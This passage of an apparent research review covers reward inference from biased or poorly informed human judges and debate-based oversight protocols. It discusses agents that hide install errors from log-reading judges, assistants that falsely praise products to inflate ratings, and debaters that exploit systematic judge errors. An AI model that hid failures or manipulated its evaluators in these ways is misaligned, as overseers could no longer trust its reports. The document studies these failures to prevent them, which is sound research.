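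Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They did not test this on people. Their simulated drivers had only one bias, and the system was given its exact strength.

### A short-sighted person on the ice

One of their examples shows both the benefit of knowing a bias and the harm in getting it wrong. A person walks on a five-by-five grid of slippery ice. Each step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side otherwise. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. The grid has two prizes, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 25 possible combinations of values.

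Suppose the prize at the top is worth 4 and the one at the bottom is worth 1. A rational person takes a detour around the hole to reach the top prize, and would do the same if the bottom prize were worth nothing, so an observer who sees the detour can't tell whether the bottom prize has any value. A short-sighted person who starts near the bottom doesn't see the top prize and heads for the bottom one if it is worth anything. An observer who sees this and knows the person is short-sighted learns that the bottom prize has some value, and draws no conclusion about the top one.

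An observer who takes this person to be Boltzmann-rational gets a very different answer, because a Boltzmann-rational person would walk to the bottom only if that prize were worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the error is. It ignores the slips, the hole and the length of the walk, so that the person just chooses between two prizes, and it sets β to 1. Before the walk, the observer gives each of the 25 combinations a probability of 4%. If the top prize were worth 4 and the bottom one 1, which is the true combination, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose the bottom prize only 5% of the time. After seeing the walk, the observer therefore lowers the probability of that combination to 0.4%. The most probable combination, at 8%, is now a top prize worth 0 and a bottom prize worth 4.

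An observer with the right human model would have raised the probability of the true combination slightly, to 5%. The observer with the wrong model would have done better to ignore the walk, and seeing more walks would make its estimate worse because the person goes to the bottom every time.

Chan and colleagues found that in both the random worlds and the driving simulation, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself, and could leave the system worse off than if it had learned nothing. The human model didn't have to be perfect, however. In many cases, a system that knew the type of irrationality but had its strength wrong still beat one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a system that modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person was looking only a few steps ahead.

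### People who are consistently off in one way

Researchers can script an error only if they know what it is. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume only that people are consistent. Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. Suppose a Boltzmann model gives route A a probability of 20%. Because the model assumes that errors are independent, it treats the four days as a 1-in-625 coincidence and still gives route A a probability of 20% on the fifth day.

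Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single choices. A policy π is a complete set of habits that gives the probability of each action in every situation. The model gives each policy a probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Good policies are therefore more likely than bad ones, but the person has a single policy and sticks to it. Each observed action shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced it. After four days on route A, the model expects the commuter to take it again.

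There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn a string of random numbers into a policy, rewarding it for producing policies that score well but differ from each other. They then had 50,000 of these policies play the task and used the results to train a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. They used no human data to train either network.

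They tested the new model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, in three different kitchens. Each game lasted about three minutes, and the model had to predict each action from the ones before it. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The new model predicted nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchen. Some players kept making the same poor move in the same situation, and the new model learned to predict it.

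The Boltzmann model failed partly because most of the recorded human actions in the game were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model improved but remained behind the other two. The new model was also slightly less accurate than the network trained on human play.

In a further test, AI partners trained with the new model worked better with a simulated player than partners trained with the Boltzmann model did. The simulated player was a network imitating recorded human play, so the test doesn't directly show how well the partners would work with people.

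These tests also gave the model the true reward, since the aim of the game is clear. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to help infer unknown rewards too, but they left that to future work. That problem is harder because, if nobody knows what the commuter wants, four days on route A could reflect a bad habit or a liking for the view.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can settle such questions. They describe a person as a set of values paired with a planner, which contains all the person's reasoning and biases and turns the values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs produce the same behaviour.

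Take an annotator who always picks the longer of two answers. At least three pairs fit perfectly.

| Planner | Values | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option worth most | R: the longer answer is worth 1, the shorter 0 | Picks the longer answer |
| Anti-rational: picks the option worth least | −R: the longer answer is worth −1, the shorter 0 | Picks the longer answer |
| Indifferent: picks the longer answer out of fixed habit | None: every answer is worth 0 | Picks the longer answer |

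The annotator may care about accuracy and take length as a sign of it. That explanation fits too, but no better than the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Their proof that this doesn't help has three steps:

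1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its values produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few extra instructions turn it into any of the three pairs in the table. For the indifferent pair, the instruction is to ignore the values and do this. For the rational pair, it is to give this action a value of 1 and everything else 0, then pick the highest. The anti-rational pair adds two minus signs.
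3. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation there could be.

Another problem is that reversing the signs of both the planner and the values in any pair leaves its behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Even if an observer found the correct explanation of a person's behaviour, there would be another about as simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

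The proof shows that the absurd explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible one is complicated, though they give supporting arguments. A sensible account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and change their minds about it. The proof also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the correct explanation is very short.

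### Adding assumptions

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what counts as a value and what as a mistake.

The Boltzmann formula with a positive β contains one such assumption, that people tend to pick what they value. This rules out the interpretation that the annotator is anti-rational, but leaves the interpretation that the annotator is rational and values length, which is wrong if the annotator cares about accuracy.

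Evidence about what happens inside a person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Both explanations fit her action, but they give her opposite values. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she was evaluating the cards or Bob's mood. Even then, the reader would need to know that the variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain have no names.

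A more practical approach is to watch people on tasks where the researcher already knows what they want. For example, an annotator could earn a bonus for correctly judging answers to problems with known solutions. If the annotator still picks longer answers that are wrong, the habit is a bias, at least on those tasks. Ghosal and colleagues did a simple version of this when they used 20 practice answers to estimate β.

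Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner this way. They worry about what could go wrong if a researcher assumes the wrong bias. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

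Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts how a person would move. Shah and colleagues tried two ways to train it:

- With known rewards, they first trained the network to reproduce a person's behaviour on tasks where they knew what the person wanted. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on other tasks.
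- Without known rewards, they learned the planner and the rewards together, but kept the planner close to optimal. This is the assumption that rules out the person who wants the opposite of everything.

Both methods also assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different areas. An annotator who overvalues length in history essays might not do so in code.

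In tests on simulated people, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned poorly, and the losses from its inaccuracy far outweighed the gains from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better than the network. Chan and colleagues later attributed this to the network's weakness and did not conclude that modelling biases is useless, since their own exact calculations showed a large benefit from modelling them. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

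### When small errors in the human model matter

No human model will be exactly right, so the size of the resulting error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result covers actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However close a human model is to the truth, and whatever the data, there is a possible person for whom the inferred values are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The person in the proof behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except at the actions that appear in the data. For example, this person might strongly favour a steering angle of exactly 12.37 degrees, but not 12.36 or 12.38. These spikes are so narrow that they hardly change the person's overall behaviour,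 but every observation falls on one.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, because somebody would have to place the errors exactly where the data are. This argument is more reassuring about ordinary human biases than about judge hacking.

The encouraging result rules out such spikes. It requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a person's preferences respond steadily to changes in value. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

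average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bound is proportional to this divergence, so halving the divergence halves the largest possible error in the values. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed values move away from the best ones. When behaviour hardly responds to values, as with the person who slips once in 8,000 or 22,000 choices, c is small and the bound is too loose to be useful.

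Some simple navigation problems do not meet the condition. But Hong and colleagues found that in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values. This held both for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from real players. The result is compatible with the damage Chan and colleagues found, because that damage came from assuming the wrong type of irrationality altogether.

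The bound has two limitations. First, it measures how far the inferred values are from the true ones, not how badly an AI would behave if it acted on them. In some environments, a small difference in values leads to very different behaviour. Second, it compares the person's choices with what the human model would predict if given the person's true values. A model paired with the wrong values can therefore predict every choice correctly and still have a large error by this measure. For example, the anti-rational explanation of the annotator fits all the data, but its human model would predict the opposite choices if given the annotator's true values. Researchers can detect this kind of error only on tasks where they already know what the person wants.

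## Judges with limited information or mistaken beliefs

A judge with clear values and no biases can still reward the wrong behaviour because they saw too little of it. When a chatbot searches the web, for example, the user who clicks thumbs up or down usually hasn't seen the pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a human judge in this situation.

In their model, the judge sees an observation o, such as a log file, instead of the full sequence of events s. From o the judge forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each sequence that might have happened. The judge then works out what the observation is worth on average:

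value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of sequence s to the judge. The judge compares two observations by applying the Boltzmann formula to these averages instead of the true values. The main results hold for any belief B, whether it comes from careful reasoning or a hunch.

### An agent that hides an error

In one example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge reads only the log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it.

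Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt at CUDA lowers the value by 5, and hiding the failure lowers it by another 1 because the judge would object to the hiding. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. The table shows the values for a judge who considers these two possibilities equally likely.

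| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |

With β = 1, a judge comparing the failed run with the run that stopped early prefers the failed one 12% of the time if the error is in the log. If the agent suppresses the error, this rises to 50%, because the two logs are identical. When the judge compares a failed run whose error was logged with one whose error was suppressed, it picks the second 88% of the time, while a judge who could see everything would pick it 27% of the time.

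If the CUDA installation works half the time, trying it with errors logged is worth 3.5 on average, and the judge also values it at 3.5. Trying it with errors suppressed is worth 3 on average, but the judge values it at 4.5. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats 4.5 as the true value and trains the agent to suppress errors.

A more suspicious judge would prevent this. With these numbers, the agent no longer gains by suppressing errors once the judge thinks the chance that a drivers-only log hides a failure is above five in six. But suspicion can also do harm. If the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a drivers-only log hides a failure values that log at −4.4, below the −2.5 average for trying CUDA with errors logged. The agent therefore learns to attempt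 an installation that usually fails, because the judge can see from a logged error that the agent hid nothing.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against the policy that is truly best for the judge. The definitions use overestimation, which is how much the judge's value for a run exceeds its true value, and underestimation, which is how much it falls short.

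- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's policy looks better to the judge than the best policy does, and causes more overestimation on average.
- **Overjustification:** the agent's policy is worth less than the best policy, and causes less underestimation on average.

Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation, and it raises average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. Attempting the hopeless installation is overjustification, which reduces underestimation from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

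They prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, and RLHF prefers some other policy to the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures. The core of the argument is one line:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but has a lower true value. Apparent value minus true value is therefore higher for the RLHF policy than for the best policy, so the RLHF policy must have either more overestimation or less underestimation.

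The judge's beliefs affect which failure occurs. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent hadn't tried. A judge who reads silence as success 90% of the time trains an agent that skips NumPy and still gets most of the credit. If the judge does so only 10% of the time, the agent installs NumPy but prints a long report the judge would prefer not to see.

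Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a synthetic judge. The agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where they had calculated it would, with four exceptions in the NumPy example. Because the synthetic judge followed their formula, the results confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how people judge.

In theory, a judge who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge would be right on average. For example, a judge who knows that an agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides its errors would take any log showing only the driver installation to mean that CUDA failed to install. Lang and colleagues call such a judge unrealistic. A later paper, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), treats the problem as a game between the agent and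 a monitor with a limited view.

### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

A learning system that knows what the judge believes can correct for those beliefs. In the CUDA example, it would know that the judge's −2 is an average over two possible events. Even then, the feedback may not reveal the judge's values. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback shows only that their average value is 11. Both could be worth 11, but a success with error messages left on could also be worth −89 and a success with them switched off could be worth 111. A system that settled on the second explanation would switch off error messages every time, and more feedback on the same kinds of log would never correct it.

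In general, feedback can't detect a change D(s) in the values if it averages to zero under the judge's belief for every observation:

Σ B(s | o) × D(s) = 0 for every o

Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, and count only those that could come from adding up rewards for individual steps. That restriction can eliminate the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that the agent stopped or that it installed the package quietly. The system can work out the value of stopping from other logs that contain the same steps. It can then work out the value of the quiet installation from what remains of the judge's value for the silent log.

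They compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the judge's beliefs, in two settings of each example. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four settings, and the other version learned the right behaviour in three. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds, where it still suppressed errors. The theory also left some ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, and they attribute the success there to luck. They also describe a case in which a set of values that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

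### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

If the system doesn't know the judge's beliefs, it can also confuse suspicion with dislike, because it can infer only the product of the two from the feedback. The judge values a drivers-only log at 3 less than an honest stop, which is a 50% chance of a hidden failure multiplied by a loss of 6 (5 for the failure and 1 for hiding it). A system that puts the judge's suspicion at 60% will infer a loss of 5 and conclude that the judge doesn't mind errors being hidden. If it assumes 30%, it will infer a loss of 10 and conclude that the judge considers hiding an error as bad as the failure itself.

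Small errors in the assumed beliefs do less harm. Assuming 52% instead of 50% gives a loss of about 5.8 instead of 6. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred values is at most a constant multiple of it. That constant can be large, though, if very different values would produce nearly the same feedback.

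It is hard to specify a judge's beliefs, even roughly. They differ from person to person and depend on what each person expects the AI to do. People who skim a log of several thousand lines also don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues suggest that modeling people's expectations about the few features they care about would be more practical.

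### Belief models built from features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this suggestion. One of its motivating cases is a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of a ball, because they believed it was grasping the ball. With information about their beliefs, the learning system could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

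Their belief model has four parts:

- the features that the judge cares about, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole
- the true strength of each feature in everything the AI might do
- the strength that the judge believes each feature has, given what the judge sees
- any limits on what the judge could value, such as knowing that the judge doesn't care which way round a scene is

Each feature has a fixed worth to the judge, which the system has to infer. The true value of an output is the sum of each feature's true strength times its worth. The judge's rating is the same sum, but it uses the strengths the judge believes the features have. In this model, a judge who sees everything can still be wrong. For example, a judge might read every line of a proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct.

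One of their examples shows how a system could learn from a judge who makes mistakes. The judge values valid code at 2 and a security hole at −10. Program A is valid but has a hole, which the judge notices, so the judge rates it −8. Program B is also valid and has the same kind of hole, but the judge misses it and rates the program 2. The difference between the ratings shows that a hole is worth −10. A system that knows about the hole in B, and knows that the judge missed it, can lower B's value to −8.

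Without program A, none of the ratings would depend on what the judge thinks of security holes. The ratings would fit a value of +10 for a hole as well as −10, and an AI trained on the inferred values might add holes deliberately. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true values if the judge's beliefs about the rated examples are varied enough. This means that the true features of anything the AI might do must be a weighted sum of the features that the judge believed those examples had. Less variety can be enough if there are limits on what the judge's values could be.

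This approach allows the judge to be wrong about some examples, but the system has to do the difficult work of finding the security hole itself. The approach helps only if the belief model is easier to specify than the judge's values, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that some belief models are useless for this reason. A model with the single feature "goodness" would fit any judge, but a researcher would already have to know the judge's values to specify how much goodness each output contains.

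Nobody can write down a person's exact features, but Lang and Forré prove that a substitute can work. The substitute must be flexible enough to reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. If its ratings also determine the values, the system will infer the right ones. A more flexible substitute leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model, so it may need more varied feedback.

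They propose building the substitute from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. These would supply both the true features and the features that the judge believes are present. They are optimistic partly because of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. If weighted sums of an AI's internal features can reproduce the concepts a person uses, the AI may be flexible enough for this role.

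Lang and Forré call this a preliminary proposal, and their paper is entirely theoretical. The same weighted sums would also have to reproduce the judge's mistaken beliefs. Finding human concepts inside a language model is some evidence that the model can represent what people care about, but weaker evidence that it can predict which security holes a particular reviewer will miss.

### Showing the judge what happens next

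Another approach is to give the judge the missing information before asking for a verdict. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to advice, where the missing information is usually about the future. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how well the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Training on such ratings rewards assistants for making people too optimistic.

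Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, asks for the rating after a simulated outcome:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and chooses one of three products or none.
2. A language model acting as a world model simulates the consequences, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs.
3. A simulated judge sees the conversations and the outcomes, and picks the better of two assistants' service.
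4. The assistant trains on these choices.

The world model's predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore has no incentive to distort them, even if they are inaccurate. For example, the assistant can't make a bad television look good in the simulation by praising it. Accuracy still matters, because the assistant could learn to recommend products that the world model consistently overrates.

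In the main experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was both the judge and the world model, and the assistants were smaller Llama models. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The assistant could see a table of the options' features, but the customer couldn't.

The customer's result scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When an assistant was trained on immediate ratings for the shopping task, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customer's score fell below zero. When the ratings were given with hindsight, both rose. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on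 hindsight ratings said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, 100 per assistant. Each participant received a requirement, asked the assistant about products and decided whether to buy one. Participants then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

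| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show that one assistant was much worse. These results came from people, although the assistants were trained on data from simulated judges. The study was still an easy test for hindsight because the products' true features were in a table and the outcome depended on a single requirement. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. If an agent had hidden an error, a simulated future would help only if the world model could infer that the error existed.

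### Do people form beliefs like this?

The shopping study also provides some evidence about how people judge. Ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell by 1.09 points once participants learned the outcome, while ratings of the other assistant hardly changed. This fits the idea that people initially rate what they believe they are getting. But Liang and colleagues didn't report measuring those beliefs. Participants may instead have rated the assistant's manner at first, without predicting the outcome, and then reacted to the bad news.

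The study supports the general claim that missing information distorts ratings, but it doesn't test whether people average over possible events according to their probabilities. Lang and colleagues assume that people do this, but concede that the assumption is unrealistic. They consider the model optimistic and expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive.

That reasoning is more persuasive for the failures than for the remedies. If RLHF can go wrong with a judge who reasons well from a partial view, there is little reason to expect a less careful judge to prevent it. But correcting a person's feedback requires a belief model that fits that person. Researchers could test such a model by asking judges how likely they think a log is to hide an error, then checking whether their answers predict which logs they prefer.

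## Judges in proofs about oversight

Proofs about debate represent people as oracles, which are much simpler than the human models above. An oracle has no values or beliefs, only an answer to each question, and the proofs differ in what they assume about those answers.

Irving and colleagues represented the human as an algorithm, H, that takes a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H can handle only small questions, while the debaters have unlimited computing power.

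One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 100, and H can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice, the first debater, answers 25, with 15 in the lower half of the range and 10 in the upper half. Bob, her opponent, says which half she miscounted. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they reach a single number, which H checks. This takes at most seven rounds.

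If Alice told the truth throughout, she wins whichever halves Bob chooses. If she claimed 26, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and Bob can keep choosing a half with a wrong count until he reaches a single number she lied about. The method matters more for huge ranges, because counting the primes among all numbers of up to n binary digits would mean checking 2^n numbers, but the debate needs only about n rounds.

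### How one reliable mistake decides a debate

Now suppose that H wrongly judges 91 (7 × 13) to be prime but is right about the other 99 numbers, an error rate of 1%. Alice claims there are 26 primes and always puts the extra one in the part of the range that contains 91. Her other counts are correct, so Bob has nothing else to challenge. The debate ends at 91, H calls it prime, and Alice wins every time. If she honestly answers 25, Bob can lead the debate to 91 himself, and she loses.

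Random errors are much less harmful than systematic ones. Suppose H has a 10% chance of misjudging any number, independently on each check. A lie about 91 then succeeds 10% of the time. If H checks the number three times and goes with the majority, the lie succeeds 2.8% of the time, and with eleven checks, 0.03%. Repeating the check doesn't correct a mistake that H makes every time. Since the debaters choose which question the judge has to answer, a judge who is always wrong on 1% of questions can be far worse than one who is randomly wrong 10% of the time.

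An argument in ordinary language can contain a bad step that most people accept. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether it agrees with what they already believe.

### Judges whose answers vary

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation even if its opponent has no limit. They treat the human as an oracle that both the debaters and the judge can question. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

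A second version allows people's answers to vary. Each question has a fixed probability of a "yes", and every answer is an independent draw. In one example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would see such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

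In this model, people can't be systematically wrong. If 75% of people would call a sound study flawed, 75% counts as the right answer. The theorem shows that debate reaches the same conclusion as very extensive human checking would, but that conclusion may be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case of a judge who answers some subset of questions wrongly.

They also require that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the reasoning. Even with K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million answers for the disputed step, because the judge has to detect differences as small as 1 in 600. The authors also used a computer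 to check a version of the proof with different constants.

The debaters need their own simulated judge because they have to predict how people would answer any question that might come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be able to do this.

The 2018 and 2023 models both depend on competition between debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops protocols that use a single AI, with no opponent, for computations that still consult an oracle.

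### Flaws that neither debater can find

Experiments at OpenAI with human debaters, which Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, exposed two problems absent from the original theory.

The first problem was ambiguity. A dishonest debater can change the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the final sub-question won't notice. One remedy is cross-examination, which means questioning a separate copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. The copies have to give consistent answers, which makes it harder to shift definitions.

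The second was the obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Alice claims that it is, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying, but to find the false claim he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Even a perfect judge can't help, because Bob doesn't know which range to ask the judge to check.

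Their protocol gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns more the further Bob's probabilities are off, provided she correctly says whether they are too high or too low. If she divides the numbers into ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing a factor. She can't tell which range contains the factor, so she will probably pick one without it, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round like this, he is off by about 1 point, and Alice gains very little from the lie.

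However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims. The guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore requires her argument to be stable. This means that if each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. If every study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of changing. By contrast, a proof with 1,000 steps that fails if any step fails has ρ = 1,000.

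The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* doubts that existing debate protocols can combine correlated evidence well, such as studies that share a faulty method.

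Stability limits the effect of small doubts spread over many subclaims, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a subclaim that people reliably misjudge. For that subclaim ε is 100%, so with ρ = 4 the bound is 400%, which rules nothing out. The last round also compares Bob's probability with the human verdict, so Bob does best by predicting what the person will say, even when the person is wrong.

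### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the answer depends on a circuit of a million simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to find out which gate Bob means, then three more to check Alice's value for the gate against its two inputs. In general,

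bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For any question that depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, so there is little room for improvement. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read doesn't help much.

These figures are counts of transcript bits, not of human judgements about whether a study is flawed or a contract is fair. This paper models the judge as an error-free procedure and leaves questions of human value for future work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) tries to minimise the number of questions put to people, but its oracle always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. Efficiency also leaves less room for error, since misreading one bit can reverse a verdict that depends on 23.

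### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving replaces the assumption that people are right with a weaker one. He represents the human as

H : X → ΔY

which means that each question in X leads to a probability distribution over the answers in Y. People may be wrong on a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones.

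To deal with these errors, Irving lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overrule the human. Bob marks the questions on which he considers people unreliable and answers them himself, but he can mark at most a fraction ε of all questions. In the prime-counting debate, if ε is 1%, Bob can mark the question of whether 91 is prime, answer no, and defeat the false claim that there are 26 primes.

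Bob can also use the allowance dishonestly. If Alice correctly says there are 25 primes, Bob can mark 89, declare that it isn't prime, and win, because one wrong answer changes the count. Alice could still defend the claim that there are at least 20 primes, since the count would only fall to 24. If the debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim still holds despite errors on a fraction ε of questions. Like prover-estimator debate, the rule gives up true claims that a few errors could overturn in order to block false ones.

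The rule also needs a definition of "all questions". Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to the judge. In the example, 91 is 1% of the numbers up to 100 but 100% of the questions a dishonest Alice brings to H.

Bob's list of marked questions could also be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol asks Cliff whether to reject each question, resets him every time, and tests him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

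A commenter on the post further objected that if the range of possible questions is broad, those relevant to one dispute may make up less than a fraction ε of it. Bob could then overrule every relevant answer, and Alice could prove almost nothing. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply proposed comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another option was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. This would show how cautious developers can be while the system still makes progress, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

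### Human error in a safety case

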